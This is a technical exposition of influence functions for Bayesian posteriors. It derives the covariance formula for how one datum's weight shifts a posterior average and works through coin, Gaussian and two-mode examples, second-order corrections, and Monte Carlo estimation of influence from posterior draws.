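# Influence functions for Bayesian posteriors: how one datum shifts a learned distribution over model parameters

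## The posterior, the weight of a datum, and influence on a point estimate

An influence function is a derivative that estimates how much the result of a statistical analysis would change if one datum counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for analyses that produce a single set of best-fitting parameter values. A Bayesian analysis produces a probability distribution over parameter values, called the posterior, and influence functions for posteriors estimate how that distribution would change with the weight of one datum.

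In practice, people mostly want to know what the learned distribution would be without a particular datum. Deleting the datum and refitting the model would answer this, but refitting takes too much computation when the model is large or when the question is asked about each of a million data in turn. Privacy law is one reason to ask. Fu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference Forgetting*, point to the European Union's data protection regulation and California's consumer privacy act, under which people can demand that a company delete their data. A company that takes such a request literally may have to discard a whole trained model to remove one person's data. Other people want to know which training examples influenced a prediction, or whether a published conclusion depends on a single record.

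### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Take a model with parameters θ, which may be one number or billions, and data z_1 to z_N. The likelihood p(z_i|θ) is the probability of datum z_i if the parameters have the value θ. The prior p(θ) is a distribution expressing how plausible each value is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies them together and rescales the product:

p(θ | z_1, …, z_N) = p(θ) · p(z_1|θ) ⋯ p(z_N|θ) / Z

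The left-hand side is the posterior. Z is the integral of the numerator over all θ, and dividing by it makes the total probability one.

Logarithms make this easier to handle. Define the loss of a datum as ℓ_i(θ) = −log p(z_i|θ), which is small when θ accounts for the datum well. Define the total loss as

L(θ) = ℓ_1(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ) − log p(θ)

The posterior is then proportional to exp(−L(θ)), so it peaks where L is smallest. Ordinary model fitting looks only for that minimum, θ̂. The prior's term in L acts as a regularisation penalty.

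A point estimate leaves out how uncertain we are about a parameter. Suppose a coin gives three heads in four tosses, θ is the probability of heads, and the prior is flat. The point estimate that best fits the data is 0.75. The posterior is proportional to θ³(1−θ), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the point estimate is still 0.75, but the posterior's standard deviation has fallen to about 0.02.

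Analysts often report the average of a quantity of interest φ(θ) over the posterior. Giordano and Broderick (2024), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, give the example of a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election from polls, which reports the posterior average of one candidate's vote share. That average depends on the data, so one can ask how it would have changed with different respondents. They warn that the shortcut of evaluating φ at the peak of the posterior can approximate the average poorly when there are many parameters relative to the data or when the posterior is far from bell-shaped.

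### The weight of a datum

To ask about one datum, multiply its loss by a weight w_i:

L_w(θ) = w_1 ℓ_1(θ) + … + w_N ℓ_N(θ) − log p(θ)

The weighted posterior is the distribution proportional to exp(−L_w(θ)). When every weight is 1, it is the ordinary posterior. Setting w_i to 0 deletes datum i, and setting it to 2 has the same effect as adding a second copy. Fractional weights correspond to no actual dataset, but the distribution is still well defined, so moving w_i from 1 to 0 gives a smooth path from the posterior with datum i to the posterior without it.

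An influence function measures how fast an estimate changes as a datum's weight starts to fall from 1. Deletion takes the weight all the way to 0, so its effect can differ from what that initial slope predicts. In the coin example, give the single tail a weight w. The weighted posterior is proportional to θ³(1−θ)^w, and its average is 4/(5+w). At w = 1 the slope is −1/9, so a straight-line extrapolation to w = 0 predicts that the average will rise from 0.667 to 0.778. The true value without the tail is 0.8. The extrapolation therefore captures five-sixths of the increase, which is decent for a dataset of four tosses where the deleted toss was the only tail.

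### The derivative of a fitted point

The classical influence function applies this idea to θ̂, the single fitted point. The short derivation below uses datum weights and largely follows *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Write θ̂(w) for the point that minimises L_w. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, is zero:

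w_1 ∇ℓ_1(θ̂(w)) + … + w_N ∇ℓ_N(θ̂(w)) − ∇log p(θ̂(w)) = 0

This holds for every choice of weights near 1, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to w_i must be zero too. The weight w_i enters in two ways. It multiplies ∇ℓ_i directly, which contributes ∇ℓ_i(θ̂). It also shifts the minimum, and by the chain rule that shift changes every term at once. The second contribution is H · ∂θ̂/∂w_i, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at θ̂. Together:

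∇ℓ_i(θ̂) + H · ∂θ̂/∂w_i = 0

Multiplying by the inverse of H gives the movement of the fitted parameters:

∂θ̂/∂w_i = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂)

One more use of the chain rule turns this into the movement of any quantity φ that depends on the parameters:

∂φ(θ̂)/∂w_i = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂)

This last expression is the classical influence function. Its rightmost factor, ∇ℓ_i, gives the direction and strength of the datum's pull on the parameters. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss surface, and its inverse converts the pull into a displacement, which is large in directions where the surface is flat and small where the other data tightly constrain the parameters. The gradient of φ then picks out the part of the displacement that changes φ.

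We can check this with the coin example. At θ̂ = 0.75, the Hessian is 3/0.75² + 1/0.25² = 21.3 and the gradient of the tail's loss is 1/0.25 = 4. The influence of the tail on θ̂ is therefore −4/21.3 = −0.1875, so the predicted estimate after deleting the tail is 0.9375. The actual estimate is 1, since the three remaining tosses are all heads.

Scaling conventions differ between papers. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) averages the losses, where the formula above sums them, and adds a small extra weight ε to one datum. Deletion then corresponds to ε = −1/N. The derivative is N times larger than in the formula above and the step is N times smaller, so the predicted effect of deletion is the same.

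### From regression diagnostics to machine learning

Influence functions have two origins in the statistics of the 1970s. One is Hampel (1974), which treated an estimator as a function of the entire data distribution and studied its first derivative to see how much a little contamination could distort the estimate. The aim was to design estimators that resist bad data.

The other root lies in everyday regression. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted a measure of how much each datum determined a least-squares fit, and showed that nobody needs to run N extra regressions to get it. If r_i is the residual of datum i (the gap between observed and fitted value), x_i its vector of inputs and X the matrix of all inputs, deleting the datum changes the fitted coefficients by exactly

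−(XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i r_i / (1 − v_i)

where v_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i. Statisticians call v_i the leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high for data with unusual inputs. Everything in the formula comes from the single fit to the full data.

One of Cook's examples used a dataset relating six economic variables to US employment from 1947 to 1962. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. Deleting it moves the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region. The year 1956 had the largest residual, adjusted for its standard error, but deleting it moves the estimate much less. An analyst who looked only for outliers would have missed 1951.

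For the same regression, the classical influence function predicts that deleting datum i will change the coefficients by −(XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i r_i. This is Cook's exact answer without the division by 1 − v_i, so the derivative understates the effect of deletion by that factor. The average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by N, so the correction is usually negligible for a big dataset and a small model, but it can be very large for individual data. *Assessment of Local Influence* (Cook, 1986) plots two cases whose deletion would disturb a fit equally, although the fit is far more sensitive to one of them near full weight. The curvatures given for the two plots imply leverages of 0.95 and 0.01. The derivative therefore gives 5% of the effect of deletion for the high-leverage case and 99% for the other.

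Cook saw the slope as more than a poor substitute for deletion. In regression, giving a case weight w means assuming that its noise has variance σ²/w instead of σ². Deletion treats the case as carrying no information, while reducing its weight slightly shows whether the conclusions would hold if the case were somewhat noisier than the analyst supposed, which is often the more realistic concern.

Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning. They calculated influence in models with thousands of parameters or more, using a recursion that applies H⁻¹ to a vector without forming the inverse. In one demonstration, they removed most of the children from a set of diabetic patients, so that three of the four left had been readmitted to hospital, and then trained a model on this data to predict readmission. The model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such error, each of the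 four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential of some 20,000 patients. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed the problem.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires θ̂ to be a minimum with zero gradient and the Hessian H to be invertible. The loss then rises in every direction from θ̂, so there is one nearby minimum to follow as the weight changes. If the loss is strictly convex, as in logistic regression with a quadratic penalty, that minimum is the only one, and refitting from any starting point will find it.

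Neural networks meet none of these conditions. Many different parameter settings produce the same outputs. For example, multiplying every parameter that feeds into a rectified linear unit by a positive number, and dividing those leading out of it by the same number, changes no prediction. The data losses are constant along the path traced by varying that number, so they contribute no curvature along it, and a Hessian with zero curvature in some direction has no inverse. Engineers also tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero, where the Hessian may have negative curvature in some directions.

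The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The damped matrix always has an inverse if λ is large enough. Koh and Liang tried this on a small image-recognition network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. Across the 100 most influential training images, predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86. This result is encouraging, but they retrained each time from the already fitted parameters, which is a much less demanding test than retraining from scratch.

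Results on larger networks were worse. Basu and colleagues ran the comparison on several image datasets and architectures in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on details like the strength of the penalty on large parameters and the choice of test example.

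Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered an explanation that rescues part of the method. They split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five pieces:

- Retraining from scratch can land in a different minimum from retraining that starts at θ̂.
- Damping is equivalent to a penalty on moving away from θ̂, and real retraining has no such penalty.
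- If the original training stopped early, retraining also continues the training, and much of the resulting change has nothing to do with the missing datum.
- A straight line stands in for a curve.
- The calculation of H⁻¹ times a vector is itself approximate.

In their experiments the first three accounted for most of the disagreement. The last two, which are the only errors of approximation, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. So the formula accurately predicts how the network would respond to losing the datum if it also had to stay close to its present parameters and predictions. This works well enough for finding mislabelled examples, and Bae and colleagues argue that this constrained response can replace retraining as the standard for judging such estimates. But someone who must show that a deleted record has left no trace needs the result of retraining from scratch, and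 the formula's prediction still differs from that.

A posterior can spread along a flat direction, where the choice of a single point would be arbitrary. The definitions of a posterior average and its derivative don't involve an inverse Hessian. The difficulty is instead in obtaining the posterior.

### How posteriors are obtained in practice

Unlike the coin model, most models have no formula for the posterior, because the constant Z is an integral over every parameter at once. Practitioners therefore draw samples from the posterior or approximate it.

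Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a long list of draws. The simplest version starts at some θ, proposes a small random step, and compares the posterior density at the new point with that at the old one. If the density is higher, the chain moves. If it is a third as high, the chain moves with probability one third and otherwise stays where it is. The constant Z appears in both densities and cancels, so it doesn't have to be computed. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The analyst discards the early draws, keeps S of the later ones, and averages φ over them. Giordano and Broderick note that one run can take a lot of computation, and repeating it for every altered dataset is usually impractical. They show that the influence of a datum on a posterior average takes the form of a covariance, which can be estimated from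 one set of draws without rerunning the chain.

Comparing densities at every step requires a pass through all the data, which is too slow for large datasets. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced, gets by with a small random batch of m data at each step. In the form that Fu and colleagues give, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ε [ (N/m) Σ ∇ℓ_i(θₜ) − ∇log p(θₜ) ] + noise

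where the sum runs over the batch, ε is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2ε in each parameter. Without the noise this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and it heads for a minimum of the total loss. The noise keeps the parameters wandering around the minimum, and its variance is just what makes the places they visit resemble draws from the posterior. (Kreer and colleagues write the step as ε/2 and the variance as ε, which is the same rule.) The match becomes exact only as the step size shrinks towards zero. For neural networks even that is doubtful: Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the standard guarantees of convergence may not hold on their loss surfaces, so the draws may carry a bias that more sampling will not remove.

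Variational inference searches a chosen family of simple distributions q for the member closest to the posterior, instead of sampling from the exact posterior. A popular choice treats the parameters as independent Gaussians, each with its own mean and standard deviation, so the search optimises two numbers per parameter. The resulting approximation is compact and quick to compute, but the choice of family limits its accuracy. Independent Gaussians, for example, cannot represent a posterior in which two parameters are correlated.

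"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions q and p, KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let q be a fair coin and p a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then KL(q‖p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51 with natural logarithms, while KL(p‖q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

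Variational inference minimises KL(q‖posterior), where q is the approximation. The unknown constant Z adds the same amount to this divergence for every q, so the search can ignore it. Software maximises the negative of the remaining terms, which is called the evidence lower bound. With the arguments in this order, the divergence grows steeply if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly if q misses a region that the posterior covers. A single Gaussian fitted to a posterior with two well-separated peaks will therefore often cover only one of them.

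## How a posterior average changes with the weight of one datum

The Bayesian influence function is the derivative of a posterior average with respect to the weight of one datum. It equals the negative posterior covariance between the quantity of interest and the loss on that datum. The proof requires only the quotient rule and a condition that permits differentiation under the integral sign.

### Deriving the covariance formula

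Write E_w[φ] for the average of φ(θ) under the weighted posterior. It is a ratio of two integrals:

E_w[φ] = A(w) / Z(w), where A(w) = ∫ φ(θ) exp(−L_w(θ)) dθ and Z(w) = ∫ exp(−L_w(θ)) dθ

The weight w_i appears in L_w only through the term w_i ℓ_i(θ), so differentiating exp(−L_w) with respect to w_i brings down a factor of −ℓ_i(θ). The normalising constant Z depends on the weight too, and its derivative is

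∂Z/∂w_i = −∫ ℓ_i(θ) exp(−L_w(θ)) dθ = −Z · E_w[ℓ_i]

The numerator has the derivative

∂A/∂w_i = −∫ φ(θ) ℓ_i(θ) exp(−L_w(θ)) dθ = −Z · E_w[φ ℓ_i]

The quotient rule combines them:

∂E_w[φ]/∂w_i = (∂A/∂w_i)/Z − (A/Z) · (∂Z/∂w_i)/Z

= −E_w[φ ℓ_i] + E_w[φ] · E_w[ℓ_i]

= −Cov_w(φ, ℓ_i)

When all weights are 1, this is a covariance under the ordinary posterior. Ohkubo and Iba (2026) present the proof the same way in *PosCoSeA*, but use log-likelihoods instead of losses, so their formula has no minus sign.

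The same steps give the derivative of the posterior density at a single point:

∂p_w(θ)/∂w_i = −(ℓ_i(θ) − E_w[ℓ_i]) · p_w(θ)

Increasing a datum's weight raises the posterior density where the datum's loss is below its posterior average and lowers the density where the loss is above it. If φ tends to be large where the loss is small, the posterior average of φ goes up. The subtracted E_w[ℓ_i] comes from the normalising constant and keeps the total probability at one.

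If φ is the loss of another datum j, the influence is −Cov(ℓ_j, ℓ_i), so the influence of i on j equals that of j on i. If φ is the datum's own loss, the influence is −Var(ℓ_i), which is never positive, so slightly increasing a datum's weight cannot worsen the average fit to it. φ doesn't have to be differentiable. For example, it can be 1 when θ is positive and 0 otherwise, in which case its average is the posterior probability that θ is positive. The classical formula uses ∇φ, so it does not apply to a function with such a jump.

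### When the derivation is valid

The derivation moves a derivative inside an integral. A standard sufficient condition for this step is that |φ ℓ_i| exp(−L_w) and |ℓ_i| exp(−L_w) are each bounded by a function of θ that has a finite integral and is the same for every w_i in an interval around 1.

Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, give conditions that are easier to check. The weighted posterior must exist for all weights between 0 and 1, except when every weight is 0, and φ, φ², ℓ_i and φℓ_i must have finite averages under it. The posterior mean and standard deviation of φ then have continuous derivatives as long as the largest weight stays away from zero. Linear regression with Gaussian noise meets these conditions. These conditions are sufficient, but Nguyen and colleagues know of no complete theory of which conditions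 are necessary.

The derivative can exist even when deleting the datum leaves no posterior. For example, if the only datum is a measurement of θ with noise variance 1 and the prior is flat over the whole line, the posterior variance is 1/w. Its derivative at full weight is −1, so linear extrapolation predicts a variance of 2 without the datum, even though the flat prior alone cannot be normalized.

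The formula also assumes that each datum has its own term in the total loss. This fails when measurement errors are correlated, as Whitehill (2026) points out for particle physics data in *Mapping data sensitivities in global QCD analysis*. One can instead define a datum's loss as the total loss with it minus the total loss without it. Setting the weight to 0 then deletes the datum properly, although the individual losses no longer sum to the total. One can also give a weight to each independent experiment, but this doesn't show the influence of single data points.

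### Origins in robust statistics and physics

Statisticians arrived at this kind of derivative by varying the prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) differentiated the posterior with respect to the prior, and Ruggeri and Wasserman (1993) studied the infinitesimal sensitivity of posterior distributions. In *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, Gustafson (1996) applied functional differentiation to posterior averages. Nguyen and colleagues credit all three, along with Giordano and Broderick, for the result they use.

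Raising w_i by a small ε multiplies the unnormalised posterior by p(z_i|θ)^ε. Multiplying the prior by that factor would have the same effect, so results about changes to the prior also apply to changes in a datum's weight. Gustafson found that measured sensitivity to the prior depends heavily on how one defines the size of a change in the prior. This problem doesn't arise with a datum's weight, which specifies both the direction and the size of the change. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) covers both cases by differentiating with respect to any parameter of the prior or the likelihood. *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (2024) derives the formula differently, following Efron (2015).

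The same formula appears in statistical mechanics. A system at temperature T occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/T), which is called a Gibbs distribution. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so it is a Gibbs distribution with the total loss as its energy and a temperature of 1. A weak magnetic field h adds −hM to the energy of a magnet with magnetisation M, and the average magnetisation rises with h at the rate Var(M)/T, which physicists call the susceptibility. A magnet whose magnetisation fluctuates a lot with no field therefore responds strongly to a weak one. In Whitehill's account of the parallel, a change to the data acts on the posterior as the external field acts on the magnet. A datum has a large influence on φ if its loss and φ covary strongly across the posterior.

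### An example with four numbers

Suppose four measurements of an unknown θ come out as 1, 2, 3 and 8. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In Gaussian models the precisions (the reciprocals of the variances) add up, and each datum's weight multiplies its precision. If the datum 8 has weight w, the posterior is Gaussian with

mean = (6 + 8w)/(4 + w) and variance = 1/(4 + w)

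*Sparse Variational Inference* (2019) gives the general version, in which θ is a vector. At w = 1 the posterior has mean 2.8 and variance 0.2.

To apply the covariance formula, let u = θ − 2.8, which has mean 0 and variance 0.2 under the posterior. Up to a constant, the loss of the datum 8 is

ℓ(θ) = ½(8 − θ)² = 13.52 − 5.2u + ½u²

For the posterior mean, φ is θ. The constant has no covariance with u, and neither does u², because the average of u³ is zero. The linear term contributes −5.2 × 0.2 = −1.04, so the derivative of the mean is 1.04. For the variance, φ is u², and only the last term contributes. Its covariance with u² is ½ Var(u²) = ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.04, so the derivative of the variance is −0.04. Differentiating the closed forms for the mean and variance gives the same answers.

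First-order deletion subtracts the derivative from the current value. For the datum 8 it predicts a mean of 1.76 and a variance of 0.24, when the exact values are 1.5 and 0.25. The same calculation for each datum gives:

| Datum | Derivative of the mean | Predicted mean after deletion | Exact mean after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| 2 | −0.16 | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
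| 8 | 1.04 | 1.76 | 1.50 |

In every row, the predicted change is 80% of the true change. The derivative treats the precision as fixed at 5, but deletion lowers it to 4, so the mean moves further than predicted. This is the leverage correction from Cook's regression formula. If the prior counts as a fifth datum with the value 0, each datum has a leverage of v = 1/5, and the derivative gives 1 − v times the effect of deletion. The datum 8 has a large effect because it lies far from the others, but its leverage is the same as theirs. The derivative of the variance is −0.04 for all four data, because in this model a measurement adds the same precision whatever its value.

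The shortfall grows when several data are removed at once. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian mean with a flat prior, the fraction of the change that the prediction misses equals the fraction of the data removed. If 1% of a dataset is dropped, the prediction misses 1% of the change. Removing both 3 and 8 in the example takes away two-fifths of the precision, and the prediction is poor, at 1.72 compared with an exact mean of 1.

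Whitehill tested first-order deletion on a less tidy problem, recovering the distributions of up and down quarks from 24 simulated measurements on protons and neutrons. The covariances matched the effects of small changes in weight. But for the parameter that sets the overall size of the down-quark distribution, refitting without a datum often gave a clearly different result from the extrapolation. This is about what one would expect, because the model has six parameters, so the average leverage in a comparable linear fit to 24 measurements would be a quarter.

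The derivative of the standard deviation is the derivative of the variance divided by twice the standard deviation, or −0.045 in the example. It helps predict whether deletion would push an endpoint of an uncertainty interval past zero. Nguyen and colleagues print this formula without the factor of 2 in the denominator, but the chain rule requires it.

Giordano and Broderick also use the derivatives to estimate how much a posterior mean would vary if someone collected a fresh sample of the same size. For the four derivatives in the table, the estimated variance is the sum of their squared deviations from their average, which is 1.16. The posterior variance, 0.2, is much smaller than this estimate because the model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the data vary far more than that.

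### Second derivatives

A second derivative accounts for some of the curvature that first-order deletion misses. Applying the covariance rule again to −E_w[φ ℓ_i] + E_w[φ] E_w[ℓ_i] gives

∂²E_w[φ]/∂w_i∂w_j = E_w[(φ − E_w[φ]) (ℓ_i − E_w[ℓ_i]) (ℓ_j − E_w[ℓ_j])]

The right-hand side is the third joint cumulant of φ, ℓ_i and ℓ_j, the three-variable counterpart of a covariance. In *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, Iba (2023) describes this formula as less well known than the first-order one but equally useful, and combines the two in a Taylor expansion. The posterior average after deleting datum i is then approximately the original average minus its first derivative with respect to the datum's weight, plus half its second derivative.

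For the datum 8 and the posterior mean, the cumulant is −0.416. Including this second-order term lowers the predicted mean after deletion from 1.76 to 1.552, much closer to the exact 1.5. The variance is measured around the posterior mean, which also changes with the weight. This change does not affect the first derivative of the variance, but it does affect the second, which is 0.016 after correcting for it. The predicted variance is then 0.248, compared with the exact 0.25.

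Further derivatives would continue to reduce the error. In this model the successive corrections to the mean form the series 1 + v + v² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − v), the factor in Cook's exact formula. The first two terms give a fraction 1 − v² of the exact change, which is 96% at a leverage of 0.2 but under 10% at a leverage of 0.95. A second derivative therefore helps little when a datum almost determines part of the fit by itself. It also improves the estimate for the four-toss coin, where the posterior isn't Gaussian, moving the predicted average without the tail from 0.778 to 0.796, against an exact 0.8.

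When we remove several data points, the terms with i ≠ j describe how the effect of removing point i depends on whether point j is still there. A first-order estimate omits these terms and adds up the separate effects.

### How the formula relates to the classical one

For the same four numbers, the Hessian of the total loss is 5 and the gradient of the datum's loss at the peak is −5.2. The classical influence on θ̂ is therefore 5.2/5 = 1.04, which equals the derivative of the posterior mean. The two methods disagree on the variance, which is the posterior average of φ = (θ − 2.8)². The gradient of φ at the peak is zero, so the classical influence is zero, but the derivative of the posterior average is −0.04.

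Kreer and colleagues derive the general relation by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred at θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹, and expanding φ and ℓ_i in powers of θ − θ̂. The product of the two linear parts gives the classical formula. The product of the quadratic parts adds a trace:

−Cov(φ, ℓ_i) ≈ −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i − ½ tr(∇²φ H⁻¹ ∇²ℓ_i H⁻¹) − …

In the example, the trace term is −½ × 2 × 1/5 × 1 × 1/5 = −0.04, which is exactly the missing influence on the variance. In general, H is a sum over N data and grows in proportion to N, so the classical term shrinks like 1/N and the trace term like 1/N². The Bayesian and classical influence functions agree for large datasets when the number of parameters is fixed and the posterior has a single well-defined peak.

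As a correction to the classical formula, however, the trace term is incomplete. A Gaussian centred at θ̂ is symmetric, so the product of the linear part of one function with the quadratic part of the other averages to zero and drops out. Actual posteriors are usually lopsided. With one parameter, let L‴ be the third derivative of the total loss at θ̂. To leading order, the posterior mean lies −L‴/(2H²) away from the peak, and the third central moment, which measures skewness, is −L‴/H³. Setting u = θ − θ̂,

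Cov(u, u²) = third central moment + 2 × (mean of u) × (variance of u) ≈ −L‴/H³ − L‴/H³ = −2L‴/H³

so the products that dropped out contribute

(φ′ ℓ_i″ + φ″ ℓ_i′) · L‴/H³

to the influence, where primes denote derivatives at θ̂. Half of this comes from the skewness and half from the shift in the mean. L‴ also grows in proportion to N, so the whole contribution shrinks like 1/N², just as the trace term does. The posterior variance differs from 1/H by enough to add another term of this order, and so do the products of linear and cubic parts, which Kreer and colleagues leave inside the remainder of their sum. The expansion that Giordano and Broderick prove for posterior averages is consistent with this: its first correction contains a term from the curvature of φ and a term from the third derivative of the log-likelihood and prior, both of order 1/N.

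The coin example shows the effect of the omission. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the exact influence of one tail on the posterior average of θ is −301/402², or −0.0018626. The classical formula gives −0.0018750. The trace term is zero because φ is θ itself, which has no curvature. Adding the linear-cubic product under the Gaussian gives −0.0018891, which is further from the exact value. Including every term of order 1/N² gives −0.0018625.

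This does not undermine the method Kreer and colleagues propose, because they estimate the covariance from samples and use the expansion only to explain how that covariance relates to the classical formula. They also note that the Gaussian approximation fails for neural networks. But adding only the trace term to a classical estimate will likely leave an error of the same order as that term.

### A posterior with two modes

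An expansion around one peak fails when the posterior has two. Suppose many accurate measurements of θ² put θ very close to 2 or −2, and the prior is symmetric about zero. Three more readings come from a detector that gives the correct sign of θ two times out of three. These readings are positive, positive and negative. Each reading doubles the odds of the sign it gives, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1 that θ is positive.

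Let φ be 1 if θ is positive and 0 if not. Its posterior average is 2/3, and we want to know how much this depends on the negative reading. The loss of that reading is log 3 when θ is positive and log 1.5 when θ is negative, a difference of log 2 = 0.693. The loss is constant within each peak, so its gradient is zero at both peaks, and the reading's classical influence on any quantity is also zero. Refitting the point estimate wouldn't reveal any dependence either, because the best-fitting value is 2 with or without the reading.

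The covariance does reflect the effect. It equals 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.693 = 0.154, so the influence is −0.154, and the first-order prediction is that deleting the reading will raise the probability of a positive θ from 0.667 to 0.821. The exact probability without the reading is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Adding the second-derivative term changes the prediction to 0.803.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, split the covariance between two data losses into a part within the modes and a part between them. The same split works for any φ. If modes A and B have posterior masses π_A and π_B, then

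Cov(φ, ℓ_i) = π_A Cov_A(φ, ℓ_i) + π_B Cov_B(φ, ℓ_i) + π_A π_B (φ̄_A − φ̄_B)(ℓ̄_A − ℓ̄_B)

where a bar denotes an average within one mode. A classical influence function approximates the covariance within the mode where the fitted point sits. The last term is the effect of moving mass from one mode to the other, and in the sign example it is the whole effect. For given differences between the modes, it is largest when they have equal mass. It singles out the data on which the modes disagree most.

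This also explains why the first-order prediction overestimated the change here, although it underestimated the change for the four numbers. As the weight of the negative reading drops to zero, the product of the masses falls from 2/9 to 4/25, so the probability changes more and more slowly. The error in first-order deletion can therefore have either sign, and a leverage correction designed for Gaussian models would have made this prediction worse.

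Estimating the between-mode term requires samples that cover both modes in the right proportions. A Markov chain that started near 2 and never crossed to −2 would give an estimated influence of exactly zero for the negative reading, as would a variational approximation that covered only the positive peak.

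## Estimating influence from posterior samples and checking it against refitting

The covariance formula requires only draws from the full-data posterior, so an analyst who already has them can estimate every datum's influence without sampling again. Because the number of draws is finite, the estimates of the effect of deleting a datum have Monte Carlo noise in addition to the error from first-order extrapolation.

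### The algorithm and its cost

Take S draws θ_1, …, θ_S from the posterior. For each draw, compute φ and the loss on every datum, and put the results in a table with one row per draw, one column for φ and N columns for the losses. The estimated influence of datum i is

−(1/S) · Σ_s (φ(θ_s) − φ̄) (ℓ_i(θ_s) − ℓ̄_i)

where φ̄ and ℓ̄_i are column averages. Filling the table takes N × S loss evaluations, and the covariances take a similar number of multiplications. The method works the same way whichever sampler produced the draws. A second quantity of interest adds only one more column.

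Estimating influence usually takes much less time than drawing the samples. In an ecological study with 87,390 observations, Nguyen and colleagues needed 12 hours to draw 8,000 samples, then less than two minutes to estimate the effect of removing the most influential data, with an uncertainty interval. The full table for that study has about 700 million entries, but a program can keep a few running sums for each datum instead of storing it.

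Estimating the influence on a posterior standard deviation requires another column for φ². Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm is missing the same factor of 2 as their formula, so its standard-deviation term needs to be halved.

### Noise in the estimated covariance

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with independent draws and large S, the estimate is approximately Gaussian around the true value, with variance

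Var[(φ − E[φ]) (ℓ_i − E[ℓ_i])] / S

Suppose φ and ℓ_i are jointly Gaussian with standard deviations a and b and correlation ρ. The squared product of their deviations then averages a²b²(1 + 2ρ²), and subtracting the square of the mean product, a²b²ρ², leaves a variance of a²b²(1 + ρ²). The covariance itself is ρab, so the relative standard error is

√((1 + 1/ρ²) / S)

In the example with the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 8, posterior draws of the mean have a correlation of −0.998 with the loss of the datum 8. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of their covariance has a relative standard error of 4.5%. If the correlation were 0.05, the same number of draws would give a relative standard error of 63%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 40,000 draws.

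Correlations that small are normal in models with many parameters. When the posterior is close to Gaussian, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of φ and ℓ_i, measured in the inner product defined by H⁻¹. The squared cosine between two random directions in p dimensions averages 1/p, so a typical correlation is about 1/√p, or 0.05 in a model with 400 parameters. The same calculation applies to covariances estimated from SGLD draws for neural networks, where p may be in the millions.

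The formula underestimates the standard error when the loss is strongly curved over the width of the posterior. The datum 3 lies close to the posterior mean of 2.8, so its loss is nearly a parabola with its minimum in the middle of the draws. The formula gives a relative standard error of 6.7% for its influence, but the exact variance gives 12%.

Influence estimates can also be least certain for outliers, the data an analyst most wants to know about. Nguyen and colleagues analyse a Gaussian model with unknown mean and noise level. A datum's influence on the posterior mean grows in proportion to its distance from the sample average, but for distant data the standard error of the estimated influence grows with the square of that distance.

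### Correlated draws

Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other, so S of them estimate the covariance less precisely than S independent draws would. If the products in the covariance sum have correlation r between neighbouring draws, r² between draws two steps apart and so on, the variance of the estimate is (1 + r)/(1 − r) times what it would be with independent draws. At r = 0.9 that factor is 19, so 4,000 draws give the same precision as about 210 independent ones.

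The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the draws one at a time, destroys this dependence and underestimates the noise. Nguyen and colleagues instead use a block bootstrap. They cut the chain into consecutive blocks of 10 draws, pick blocks at random with replacement until they have a chain of the original length, and recompute the influence estimates. They repeat this 200 times, without running new MCMC, and use the middle 95% of the results as an uncertainty interval.

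If the blocks are too short, the estimated variance is too low. Blocks of 10 recover 87% of the variance when r = 0.5 but only 38% when r = 0.9, because draws in neighbouring blocks are still strongly correlated. Giordano and Broderick follow a safer rule and choose blocks that are long compared with the time over which the chain's draws stay correlated.

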